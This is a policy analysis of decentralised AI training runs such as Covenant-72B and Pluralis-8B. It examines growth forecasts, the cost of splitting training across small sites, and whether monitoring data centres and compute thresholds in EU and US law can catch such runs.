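Covenant-72B comes within two points of LLaMA-2-70B on average, with a little over half the compute. Better training data probably explains part of this, since developers have learned a lot about filtering web text since 2023. Its lead on MMLU also depends on the last 1.3% of the training text, which was higher-quality material that included instructions, mathematics and code. Before that stage it scored 62.5%, below both other models. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Still, training over the internet does not seem to have done drastic harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter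 that people would have been pleased to use such a model in 2023 or 2024 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

The reported connection speeds don't fit the reported timings. Lidin and colleagues assume that no node downloads faster than 500 megabits per second or uploads faster than 110, and they report an average of 70 seconds of communication per round. With 20 minutes of computing, that makes the chips busy 94.5% of the time. But SparseLoCo sends 896 bits for every block of 4,096 parameters, so

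message size = 72.7 billion ÷ 4,096 × 896 bits ≈ 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

upload time = 16 billion bits ÷ 110 million bits per second ≈ 145 seconds

download time from 19 other nodes = 19 × 16 billion bits ÷ 500 million bits per second ≈ 600 seconds

At the stated connection limits, uploading alone would take twice as long as the 70 seconds reported for the whole communication phase. Uploads and downloads together would take about 12 minutes, and the chips would be busy only 62% of the time. To finish in 70 seconds, each node would have to download at more than 4 gigabits per second. The most likely explanation is that the nodes had much faster connections than the stated limits, since machines with eight B200s are usually in data centres. If so, Covenant-72B is good evidence that separate data centres can train a model over the internet, but much weaker evidence that home connections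 would be enough.

The same settings show how small the network was. In each round, a node processed 11.8 million tokens in 1,200 seconds. With 20 nodes,

speed = 20 × 6 × 72.7 billion × 11.8 million ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

This is what 107 H100s would deliver at the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier. Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would make a frontier data centre about 300 times as fast. Epoch's figure is almost exactly ten times the one calculated from Lidin and colleagues' settings, so it may include an extra zero by mistake. On the lower figure, the data centre was about 3,500 times as fast as the network.

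Covenant AI's founder left the network in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled it, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Other participants restarted the software under the name Teutonic and announced plans to train a trillion-parameter model in May. At the speed of the Covenant-72B run, training such a model on 1.1 trillion tokens would take about two and a half years if every parameter were active for every token.

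By August, Teutonic had finished a 10-billion-parameter model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest in which participants worked separately, not jointly, to train improved versions of the current best model. A challenger replaced that model if it predicted text reliably better, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. The planned successor has 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active for any one token, but the copy greyAll posted in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* still has random weights. The successor would need to train on about 11 trillion tokens to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

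### Pluralis-8B

Only people with a powerful server could join the Covenant-72B run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Pluralis Research tried to use much smaller machines. The company divided the model's layers into seven stages, and each machine held only one stage. Each machine had a single chip and needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. Pluralis used its own compression method to shrink the activations sent between stages 100-fold.

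Machines holding the same stage also had to keep their weights in sync. Every 20 steps they averaged a different 5% of their weights while training continued, so they averaged each weight once every 400 steps. A machine that joined late spent 400 steps taking in these averages and another 100 warming up its optimiser before its own weights counted towards the averages.

The run lasted 40 days, and 330 outside machines took part at some point. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network kept training at about 170,000 tokens per second. It processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster would for the same nominal chip speed. When many machines left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly, then fell back within a few thousand steps.

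The model's loss stayed slightly above that of a run on a reliable central cluster. This comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm. It doesn't show how much the compression affected the loss, because the central run used the same compression and averaging. The comparison also ended after 27,000 steps, less than halfway through the main run.

Pluralis supplied a large share of the computing power. It ran all 24 machines in the first and last stages, plus four in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 middle-stage machines were as fast on average as the other 24, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the network's nominal speed. The whole network was nominally as fast as about 40 H100s running at 16-bit precision.

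Many of the outside machines were not ordinary home computers either. Their median memory was 504 gigabytes, far more than a gaming PC has. The share using an L40S (a data-centre chip) or an RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation chip) rose from 46% in late May to 58% by late June. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* mentions instances from major cloud providers among the hardware in its runs, so some contributors presumably rented their machines.

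More people wanted to join than the network could use. Pluralis admitted 208 of the 612 clients that asked, but only about 60 machines at a time. Adding more was difficult. Coordination messages took nine to ten times as long once outsiders joined. The last stage was the bottleneck, but Avraham and colleagues didn't add machines to it because extra copies of that stage might have drifted further apart.

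An earlier run, Node0-7.5B, involved more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips, Pluralis reports, but trained on only 36.6 billion tokens. The latest, Pluralis-13B, was a systems test in September 2026 that trained on 62.4 billion tokens. It took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule, a sixth of the compute used for Pluralis-8B.

### Larger models, little training

A network can run a few training steps on a model of almost any size, so a parameter count means little without a token count. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had trained "the largest decentralized AI model on record" eight months before Covenant-72B. The model, DiLoCoX-107B, has 107 billion parameters.

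0G's own paper, *DiLoCoX*, describes training the model for only 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The run used 160 chips in 20 nodes. The engineers used software to slow the connections between nodes to 1 gigabit per second, and didn't test the method over the real internet. 0G calls the run a proof of concept.

The test model's final loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary data parallelism. At a loss of 4.20, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 67. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism on the same slow links. At that rate, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens used to train Covenant-72B would still take more than nine years. The test is evidence that heavy compression can work on a large model, but it didn't produce a useful model or involve distant machines.

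In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration with an even larger, 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes connected by the internet. He presents it as evidence that the software works, and it belongs in the same category.

### Epoch AI's forecast, a year later

Epoch AI doesn't expect slow connections to stop open networks from growing. INTELLECT-1 used only two simple methods to reduce traffic. By Epoch AI's estimate, sending smaller and sparser updates would let the same connections support a model eight times as large. Training that model would take about 64 times as much compute, because larger models also need more text. Letting the chips train during transfers could double the model size again and raise compute another fourfold. Together these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although nobody has tested them all at that scale.

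The forecast then turns on growth rates. The largest open-network runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 times a year. Frontier training runs were growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of four every year, and

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5)

A gap of 1,000 gives five years. Epoch AI's own answer is five and a half, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000.

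Open networks fell far behind this trend in 2026. Keeping up would have required a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times the compute of Consilience 40B. Covenant-72B used about a twelfth of that, and Pluralis and Teutonic later trained much smaller models. This is only one year, and a single big run could restore the trend, but no network has yet shown that it can gather the chips for one.

Frontier runs have grown in the meantime. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth of 5 times a year would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. Estimating from hardware gives a similar figure. The largest single site in May 2026 had the capacity of about 760,000 H100s, which could carry out 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Both figures are estimates rather than measurements of actual runs, but they suggest that the gap has widened to a factor of between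 5,000 and 11,000.

| Gap | Yearly growth of open networks | Yearly growth of the frontier | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (December 2025) | 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 |
| 5,000 (December 2026, low estimate) | 20 times | 5 times | 6.1 |
| 11,000 (December 2026, high estimate) | 20 times | 5 times | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 10 times | 5 times | 12.3 |

Even at the old growth rate, open networks would now catch up around 2033. If their growth slowed to tenfold a year, they would catch up around 2039. Epoch AI had judged it unlikely that they would reach the frontier this decade, and after the past year that judgement seems more likely to be right.

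### How much computing power could a network gather?

Rapid growth also has to end when a network runs out of chip owners willing to join. Epoch AI estimated that limit using two large networks from outside AI.

Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is less than 1% of the compute a frontier training run will likely use in late 2026.

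This may underestimate what volunteers could offer now. The outside machines in Pluralis-8B had an average nominal speed of about 290 trillion FLOP per second, and training used about 20% of it. At that rate, about 41,000 of them would match Folding@home at its peak. If a network of a million machines worked equally well, it could carry out about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, as much as training Grok 4 took. Matching a late-2026 frontier run would take 5 to 10 million machines.

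The second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose mining network has about $30 billion worth of machines and infrastructure. Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI models, but the network shows how much investment a system without a central owner can attract. Epoch AI estimates that $30 billion would pay for a gigawatt data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Its separate design for a 10-gigawatt cluster implies about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the same money. In December 2025, the lower figure was six times Grok 4's compute, but a year later it is about the size of one frontier training run.

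| Source of computing power | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B's network with 20 nodes | 7 × 10²³ |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| A million machines like those in Pluralis-8B | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1% of the world's frontier AI chips | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| $30 billion of AI data centre | 3–6 × 10²⁷ |
| Frontier run in late 2026 | 2.5–5 × 10²⁷ |

Epoch AI concludes that open networks have room to train with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. If the compute limits are about right, open networks would reach them well before catching up with the frontier.

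The world certainly has enough chips for a frontier training run. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the total stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of it. Koopmanschap and Barten later counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each is as fast as one H100, a late-2026 frontier run needs between 2% and 4% of them for 100 days. Covenant-72B's network used the equivalent of about one in 190,000. Epoch AI suggests that a significant fraction of the world's chips may sit idle for long periods, but it doesn't estimate the fraction.

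### Would the owners join?

Optimists think many owners would. Jake Brukhman, co-founder of the investment firm CoinFund, argues in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) that independent contributors are closing the gap faster than the United States or China. He writes that a company has to pay for buildings, cooling and a grid connection as large as a small city's, while a network can use devices people already own, wherever there is electricity. He compares big data centres to IBM's mainframes, which lost out to personal computers.

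Gensyn, which runs a marketplace for computing power, draws on the history of volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which used more than 5 million volunteers' computers to search for extraterrestrial life. BlockEden.xyz reports that Gensyn had the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s on the day its network opened in April 2026. If those chips ran together for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, they could carry out 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times Covenant-72B's compute. However, a marketplace divides its chips among many customers, so gathering them all for one training run would be difficult.

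Both have money at stake. Gensyn's business depends on people using such networks, and CoinFund was among the investors that put $7.6 million into Pluralis in 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*). Brukhman is also generous about the size of the Pluralis-8B run, writing that it used thousands of chips, whereas Avraham and colleagues count 330 outside machines with one chip each. Those machines had a median memory of 504 gigabytes, which doesn't suggest that most were devices people already had at home.

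The main economic objection is that the owner of a good chip can usually earn more by renting it out for use in a data centre. A network that processes 63% as many tokens per chip-hour as a cluster, as Pluralis-8B did, needs 1.6 times as many chip-hours for the same training. If the network pays the market price for chip time, it spends 60% more per token than a competitor with a cluster, before any loss of quality from having many replicas. If it pays the same price per token, the chip's owner earns 37% less. Epoch AI similarly expects frontier companies to avoid decentralised training because they can afford to build more efficient data centres.

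A network can get round this by using chips that have little value elsewhere, such as idle gaming cards. These are numerous, but each can hold only a small part of a large model, and coordinating 60 of them was already difficult. Donated computing time also helps only while volunteers stay interested. SETI@home and Folding@home used spare capacity on ordinary computers, whereas Pluralis-8B needed a high-end graphics card and at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

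Unlike a rental customer, Pluralis wants contributors to share in the value of the finished model. It hopes to protect that value by making sure that no participant ever holds all the weights. Whether a share would be worth more than rent depends on whether the model could compete with the free models that companies already release.

Covenant-72B's network paid contributors in cryptocurrency, which attracted owners of expensive chips but also tied the supply of chips to a volatile price. When Covenant AI's founder left and sold about $10 million worth of the currency, its price fell by more than 20% within hours. But a rising price could attract chips very quickly, as it did for Bitcoin. This is probably the most plausible way for an open network to grow much faster than the past year suggests.

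Supporters of open AI development can also donate computing power directly to one project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on compute from a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model has 23 billion active parameters and a planned 18 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single donor thus provided enough compute for a training run five times as large as Covenant-72B's.

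## Would watching large data centres still catch the training that matters?

The case for monitoring large data centres is a chain of claims:

1. A model dangerous enough to regulate takes a great deal of compute to train.
2. That much compute needs a large site.
3. Outsiders can see a large site.
4. So a government that watches the large sites will know who is training dangerous models.

Decentralised training could let developers carry out large training runs without large data centres. The amount of compute used to train a model is also becoming a weaker guide to how dangerous the model is, for reasons largely unrelated to where the chips are.

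### How much compute does a dangerous model need?

Nobody has measured how much compute makes a model dangerous. Laws use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, but better algorithms keep raising the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four.

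Some comparisons suggest even faster change. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But benchmarks probably overstate what small models can do, because these models can learn from the outputs of larger ones without acquiring all their abilities.

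The largest pre-training run doesn't always produce the best model either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the growth of earlier GPT models. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that it used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth as much.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need more compute. This is a good reason to monitor large sites for new capabilities, which the largest runs will probably reach first. But it does little to address worries about a fixed level of skill, for example at breaking into computer systems, because monitoring large sites might catch the first developer to reach that level and miss those who reach it later with less compute.

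### How large does the site have to be?

Existing thresholds are so low that a developer could cross them at a site of modest size. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 carries out about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. xAI's Colossus used 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. A single site would therefore need roughly the following power to finish a run in 100 days:

| Training run | FLOP | Power needed |
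|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 2 megawatts |
| Threshold in California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 22 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 110 megawatts |
| Frontier run in late 2026 | 2.5–5 × 10²⁷ | 540–1,090 megawatts |

Newer chips need less power for the same work, and Epoch AI finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to spot. A training run at either legal threshold is therefore well below what outsiders can reliably see, even if all the chips are in one building. The thresholds also stay fixed while data centres grow. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could complete more than 20 such runs every month, and GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the EU threshold.

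Smaller sites also look less distinctive. The Federation of American Scientists notes that they may occupy existing buildings or city centres and lack the visual signs of a large campus. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through company announcements, news reports and social media before it studies satellite images. An owner who wanted to stay unnoticed would not announce a site.

Watching large sites from outside can therefore reveal who is able to train at the frontier, but not who has crossed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators rely on developers' own reports for that, as Ansari observes.

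### Linked data centres and open networks

The case for monitoring large data centres mostly holds even when training is split across linked sites, because each site is still very large. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough compute for a frontier model, even across all their sites, so a government could track those companies and their chip purchases.

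Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. But the owner of a chip is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at 20% to 30% at the end of 2025, and that of the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta at roughly 15%. That leaves about half the world's AI compute or more for other uses, including cloud customers and systems that recommend videos and posts. The few companies that own most of the compute rent it to many customers. Transformer suggests that cloud companies should share information so that a customer can't split a training run between them unnoticed.

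Training Covenant-72B required no dedicated network. This weakens Transformer's other argument, that anyone using small sites would have to connect them with huge amounts of new fibre, which would be easy to notice. However, Covenant-72B used thousands of times less compute than a frontier run.

Open networks don't need a large site, but they have to find contributors, so they advertise, publish their methods and often show their progress live. A regulator can learn about their training runs by reading the organisers' websites. The networks are still far too small to train a frontier model.

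Jack Clark warned in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that training on many separate pools of compute "breaks some of the assumptions of AI policy". The evidence better supports Epoch AI's narrower conclusion that enforcement which depends on large data centres can't reach models small enough for an open network to train. As these networks grow, larger models will escape such rules too.

### What would small-site training cost?

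Small-site training is the hardest case, because the developer needs no public recruits and has a reason to keep quiet. Rahman's study gives the most detailed estimate of its cost. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff have proposed a treaty to halt development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

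Rahman used a simulator based on published experiments to estimate what a wealthy developer could train if every site stayed below that limit and had only an ordinary internet connection. Nobody has carried out the simulated runs, and the largest would take hundreds of times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

The simulator converts the work the chips do into the amount of compute that would produce an equally good model in one place:

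equivalent compute = raw compute × distance efficiency × model-size efficiency

Distance efficiency accounts for the losses from synchronising rarely (2% to 10%) and from compressing the updates (about 1%). The largest loss usually comes from combining many replicas, which can leave as little as 15% of the compute's value. Splitting the model between sites adds a further loss, from compressing its activations.

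The model-size adjustment is needed because small sites don't have enough memory for a very large model. A developer with plenty of compute can instead train a smaller model on far more text, but beyond a certain point, a larger model trained on less text would be better for the same compute.

Rahman names each run after its compute once the distance losses are taken off. Dividing by the paper's efficiency figures gives the raw compute:

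| Run | Hardware cost | Raw compute (FLOP) | After distance losses | After the model-size adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The largest run uses about 12 times as much compute as a well-planned run in one place would need to produce an equally good model. It costs over 120 times as much as the 10²⁵ run, but its equivalent compute is only 3.3 times as high. A developer can cross the lower thresholds fairly cheaply, but each extra dollar soon adds very little equivalent compute.

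The prices cover chips, servers and networking equipment. Buildings, electricity, staff and failed attempts would all add to them.

### How far can the estimates be trusted?

The low end of the table is quite believable. Covenant-72B's training run over the internet already used almost half of 10²⁴ FLOP, with more replicas than Rahman's cheapest run would need. The larger runs depend on several assumptions that favour the evader.

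One is that the developer can train for up to 740 days. In a fast-moving field, a very long run makes no sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips, algorithms and funding will finish first with a better model. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest sensible run:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement. At recent rates, hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, software 3-fold and spending 3.5-fold:

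1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or 4.5 months

Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow these rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which raises the limit to about two years. To do the same work in 4.5 months, a developer would need about 5.4 times as many chips. The 10²⁵ run would then cost roughly $170 million and the 10²⁶ run more than $20 billion, before counting the extra losses from adding sites. Rahman notes that even six-month runs could far exceed the thresholds. The cost of exceeding them depends heavily on whether a treaty has already slowed everyone else down.

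The developer also needs enough text. Rahman says the largest runs would take tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has gathered from the open web. The paper's figures for compute and model size imply much more, about 235 trillion tokens for the 10²⁶ run, or 16 times what DeepSeek used for V3. A developer without that much text would have to train on the same text repeatedly, and the model would learn less each time.

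The formulas for lost efficiency are another weak point. Rahman fitted them to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. The formulas assume that the penalty for using many replicas keeps shrinking as models grow, but the runs by Charles and colleagues leave this in doubt above 2.4 billion parameters.

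Splitting the model between sites adds uncertainty. More cautious assumptions about the harm from compressing activations reduce the equivalent compute of a very large network by 49%.

Rahman also treats Covenant-72B as confirmation that communication would take little of the chips' time, but that run probably used much faster connections than an ordinary internet line.

Some errors could instead make decentralised training look harder than it is. Rahman describes most of the extrapolations as pessimistic, and better ways of combining replicas have appeared since the experiments they are based on. The finding that small sites could together pass 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore much more certain than the estimated price of passing 10²⁶.

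### Would the models be near the frontier?

The figures in Rahman's paper don't support its conclusion that small-site training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". After both adjustments, the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the estimate in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 24 times as much compute, and a frontier run in late 2026 probably takes 120 to 240 times as much.

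A developer starting now would do better than GPT-4 by using newer algorithms, but the leading companies have those too. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, the time before a run of this size could match today's frontier is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(3)

For a gap of 120 to 240, this comes to between 4.4 and 5 years, and the training itself could take another two. The $31 million run would get there only about 13 months later than the $3.8 billion one, so an evader could wait that long instead of spending 120 times as much, provided that the new algorithms become public. If software progress slowed as much as Rahman expects under a treaty, the wait would be about three years.

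Monitoring large sites could therefore delay a secretive developer by several years. The estimate is rough because it assumes that improvements in ordinary training help training spread across small sites just as much.

Rahman's concern is easier to understand if the treaty is already limiting everyone else to 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be 21 times the limit, and other countries might fear that more would follow. The run could be a serious breach even though it would be far below the level companies reach today.

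### Who would pay for it?

A leading AI company has little reason to spread its training across small sites. Rahman estimates that training at the 10²⁵ level costs about three times as much on small sites as in one place, which implies a cost of about $10 million in one place. He calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present. If hardware costs rise in line with compute, a single site could match the $3.8 billion run with a little over $20 million of hardware. California's SB 53 has penalties of up to $1 million, and it requires openness about risks but doesn't forbid the training.

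Criminals and small companies could afford the cheaper runs, but they can download a better model. Meta gives away Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than the equivalent compute of Rahman's largest run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. As long as companies keep releasing models like these, hardly anyone has a reason to pre-train a weaker one in secret.

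Further training of an open model is a more realistic concern. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and Rahman expects both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to be easier to spread out. A developer could take a strong open model and improve it for one harmful purpose without a large site. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns of a similar problem with running the finished model, since many small deployments may add up to a frontier-scale one without any of them being large enough to detect.

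A state that had signed a treaty and wanted to cheat is the most plausible actor to attempt Rahman's largest run. It could afford the $3.8 billion, which is about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the New Carlisle data centre, and it would have a lot to gain if its rivals had stopped. Rahman argued in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that even such an operation would be "highly unlikely" to stay secret if the treaty combined monitoring with its other safeguards.

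### Does compute still matter?

Kryś and colleagues don't expect decentralised training to make compute less important, because it changes where developers can use their chips but doesn't reduce how many they need. The largest companies can also copy any method an open network invents. The most advanced chips will stay expensive, partly because their fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most compute to keep their lead, and export controls on chips to remain useful.

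Rahman's figures support Kryś and colleagues on the number of chips, since training at small sites wastes so much of the chips' work. An evader who trains this way is harder to detect but has to obtain more hardware. But a company's lead doesn't protect anyone from a less advanced model that is already dangerous. The argument by Kryś and colleagues is stronger on who will build the best models than on whether governments will know about all the harmful ones.

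Ball doubts that any compute threshold can last. If a threshold stays fixed while compute gets cheaper, it covers more and more small companies. If lawmakers raise it, it misses efficient models with the same capabilities. Splitting a run makes this worse, because an evader can work out from the published limit how small each part has to be.

Ball wrote after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, when it was still unclear whether one training run could use different kinds of chips or data centres with different owners. Developers have since done both, though not at frontier scale. Ball thought it unlikely that training would ever spread to millions of personal devices, and nothing so far contradicts that.

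Ball's larger, political objection is that strict controls could resemble the "War on Drugs" and push development out of sight, leaving governments with less control than before. This is a real drawback of very low thresholds, which would give far more people a reason to hide their work. The objection applies much less to rules that cover only a few large companies, and Ball accepts that thresholds can work for that limited purpose.

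In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller rejects the whole approach. Mueller argues that AI is one use of a worldwide system of data, computing power, networks and software, not a separate technology that governments can single out, so controlling it would require "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would instead regulate particular applications of machine learning. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade.

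Mueller's argument is convincing against any plan to catch every training run. It is less convincing against a plan to watch the largest ones, which still need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. A government can track those chips without controlling the rest of the world's computers. Regulating applications also leaves a gap, because someone who uses a model to plan an attack won't apply for a licence. Rules on training are meant to reach the developer before that happens, but they can do so only if someone has noticed the training.

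## Do current laws cover a model trained in many places by many people?

A regulator who notices a training run can act only if some law applies to it. Laws based on compute use two kinds of rule. A model rule counts all the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. A cluster rule requires the owner of a large enough group of chips to report it, whatever model it trains. Splitting a run between sites doesn't change the total under a model rule, although it makes a wrong or missing total harder to detect. But it can take the hardware outside a cluster rule.

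| Rule | What it covers | Can splitting a run avoid it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose models, normally above 10²³ FLOP | No | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
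| US Executive Order 14110, model rule | Models above 10²⁶ operations | No | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, cluster rule | Clusters in one data centre above 10²⁰ operations per second | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Rules that count a model's compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower EU threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only do one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them unless the EU's Court of Justice interprets the Act differently.

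The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold. It presumes that a model above this threshold is among the most capable and poses a systemic risk. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Neither threshold depends on where the chips are, and the Commission's counting rules suit decentralised training well. If a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, as in DiLoCo and similar methods, the compute behind all of those weights counts. Suppose ten sites train replicas of one model and each uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold. The total is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the threshold.

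For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission also counts the compute used to generate training data, including data the developer discards. This should cover the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning; generating them took about four-fifths of that stage's compute in INTELLECT-2. Generated data that anyone can access is exempt, so a network that published all its answers might be able to leave out the compute used to generate them. Developers can also leave out the compute used for failed experiments and for training a larger model whose outputs they use as training data.

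Developers have to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. They can base the estimate on chip usage or on the model's design, and it only has to be accurate to within 30%. The design-based method would be much easier for an open network, because it can multiply parameters by tokens without knowing what chips its members own.

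Checking the estimate is harder. Ansari finds that none of the rules in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom came with an independent technical way to verify reported compute. (The United Kingdom relies on voluntary testing agreements with developers.) An inspector who doubts the figure for a run on one site can ask for that site's records, but the records for an open network may be scattered among dozens of owners in different countries.

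The European Commission has strong powers over a developer it can identify. It can demand information, test the model, require its withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers started on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold, but Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for keeping it up to date. He cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Raising it would leave today's open networks even further below the threshold for the systemic-risk duties.

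California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As Rahman summarises it, the law requires developers to be open about their models and report incidents, and it bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a volunteer network would escape them even if it trained a model above the threshold.

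New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposed national framework to send to Congress. The order couldn't override state laws by itself, because pre-emption takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The outcome matters a lot for compute thresholds because the earlier federal reporting rule no longer exists.

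### Rules that count chips in one place

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained both kinds of rule. The text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report any cluster that met three conditions:

1. The machines were in a single data centre.
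2. Networking faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through other machines.
3. Their theoretical peak speed for AI training was 10²⁰ operations per second.

The order's conditions, which included a network speed of 100 gigabits per second, applied only until the Commerce Department set its own. In September 2024 the department proposed raising that speed to 300 gigabits per second (Federal Register, 2024).

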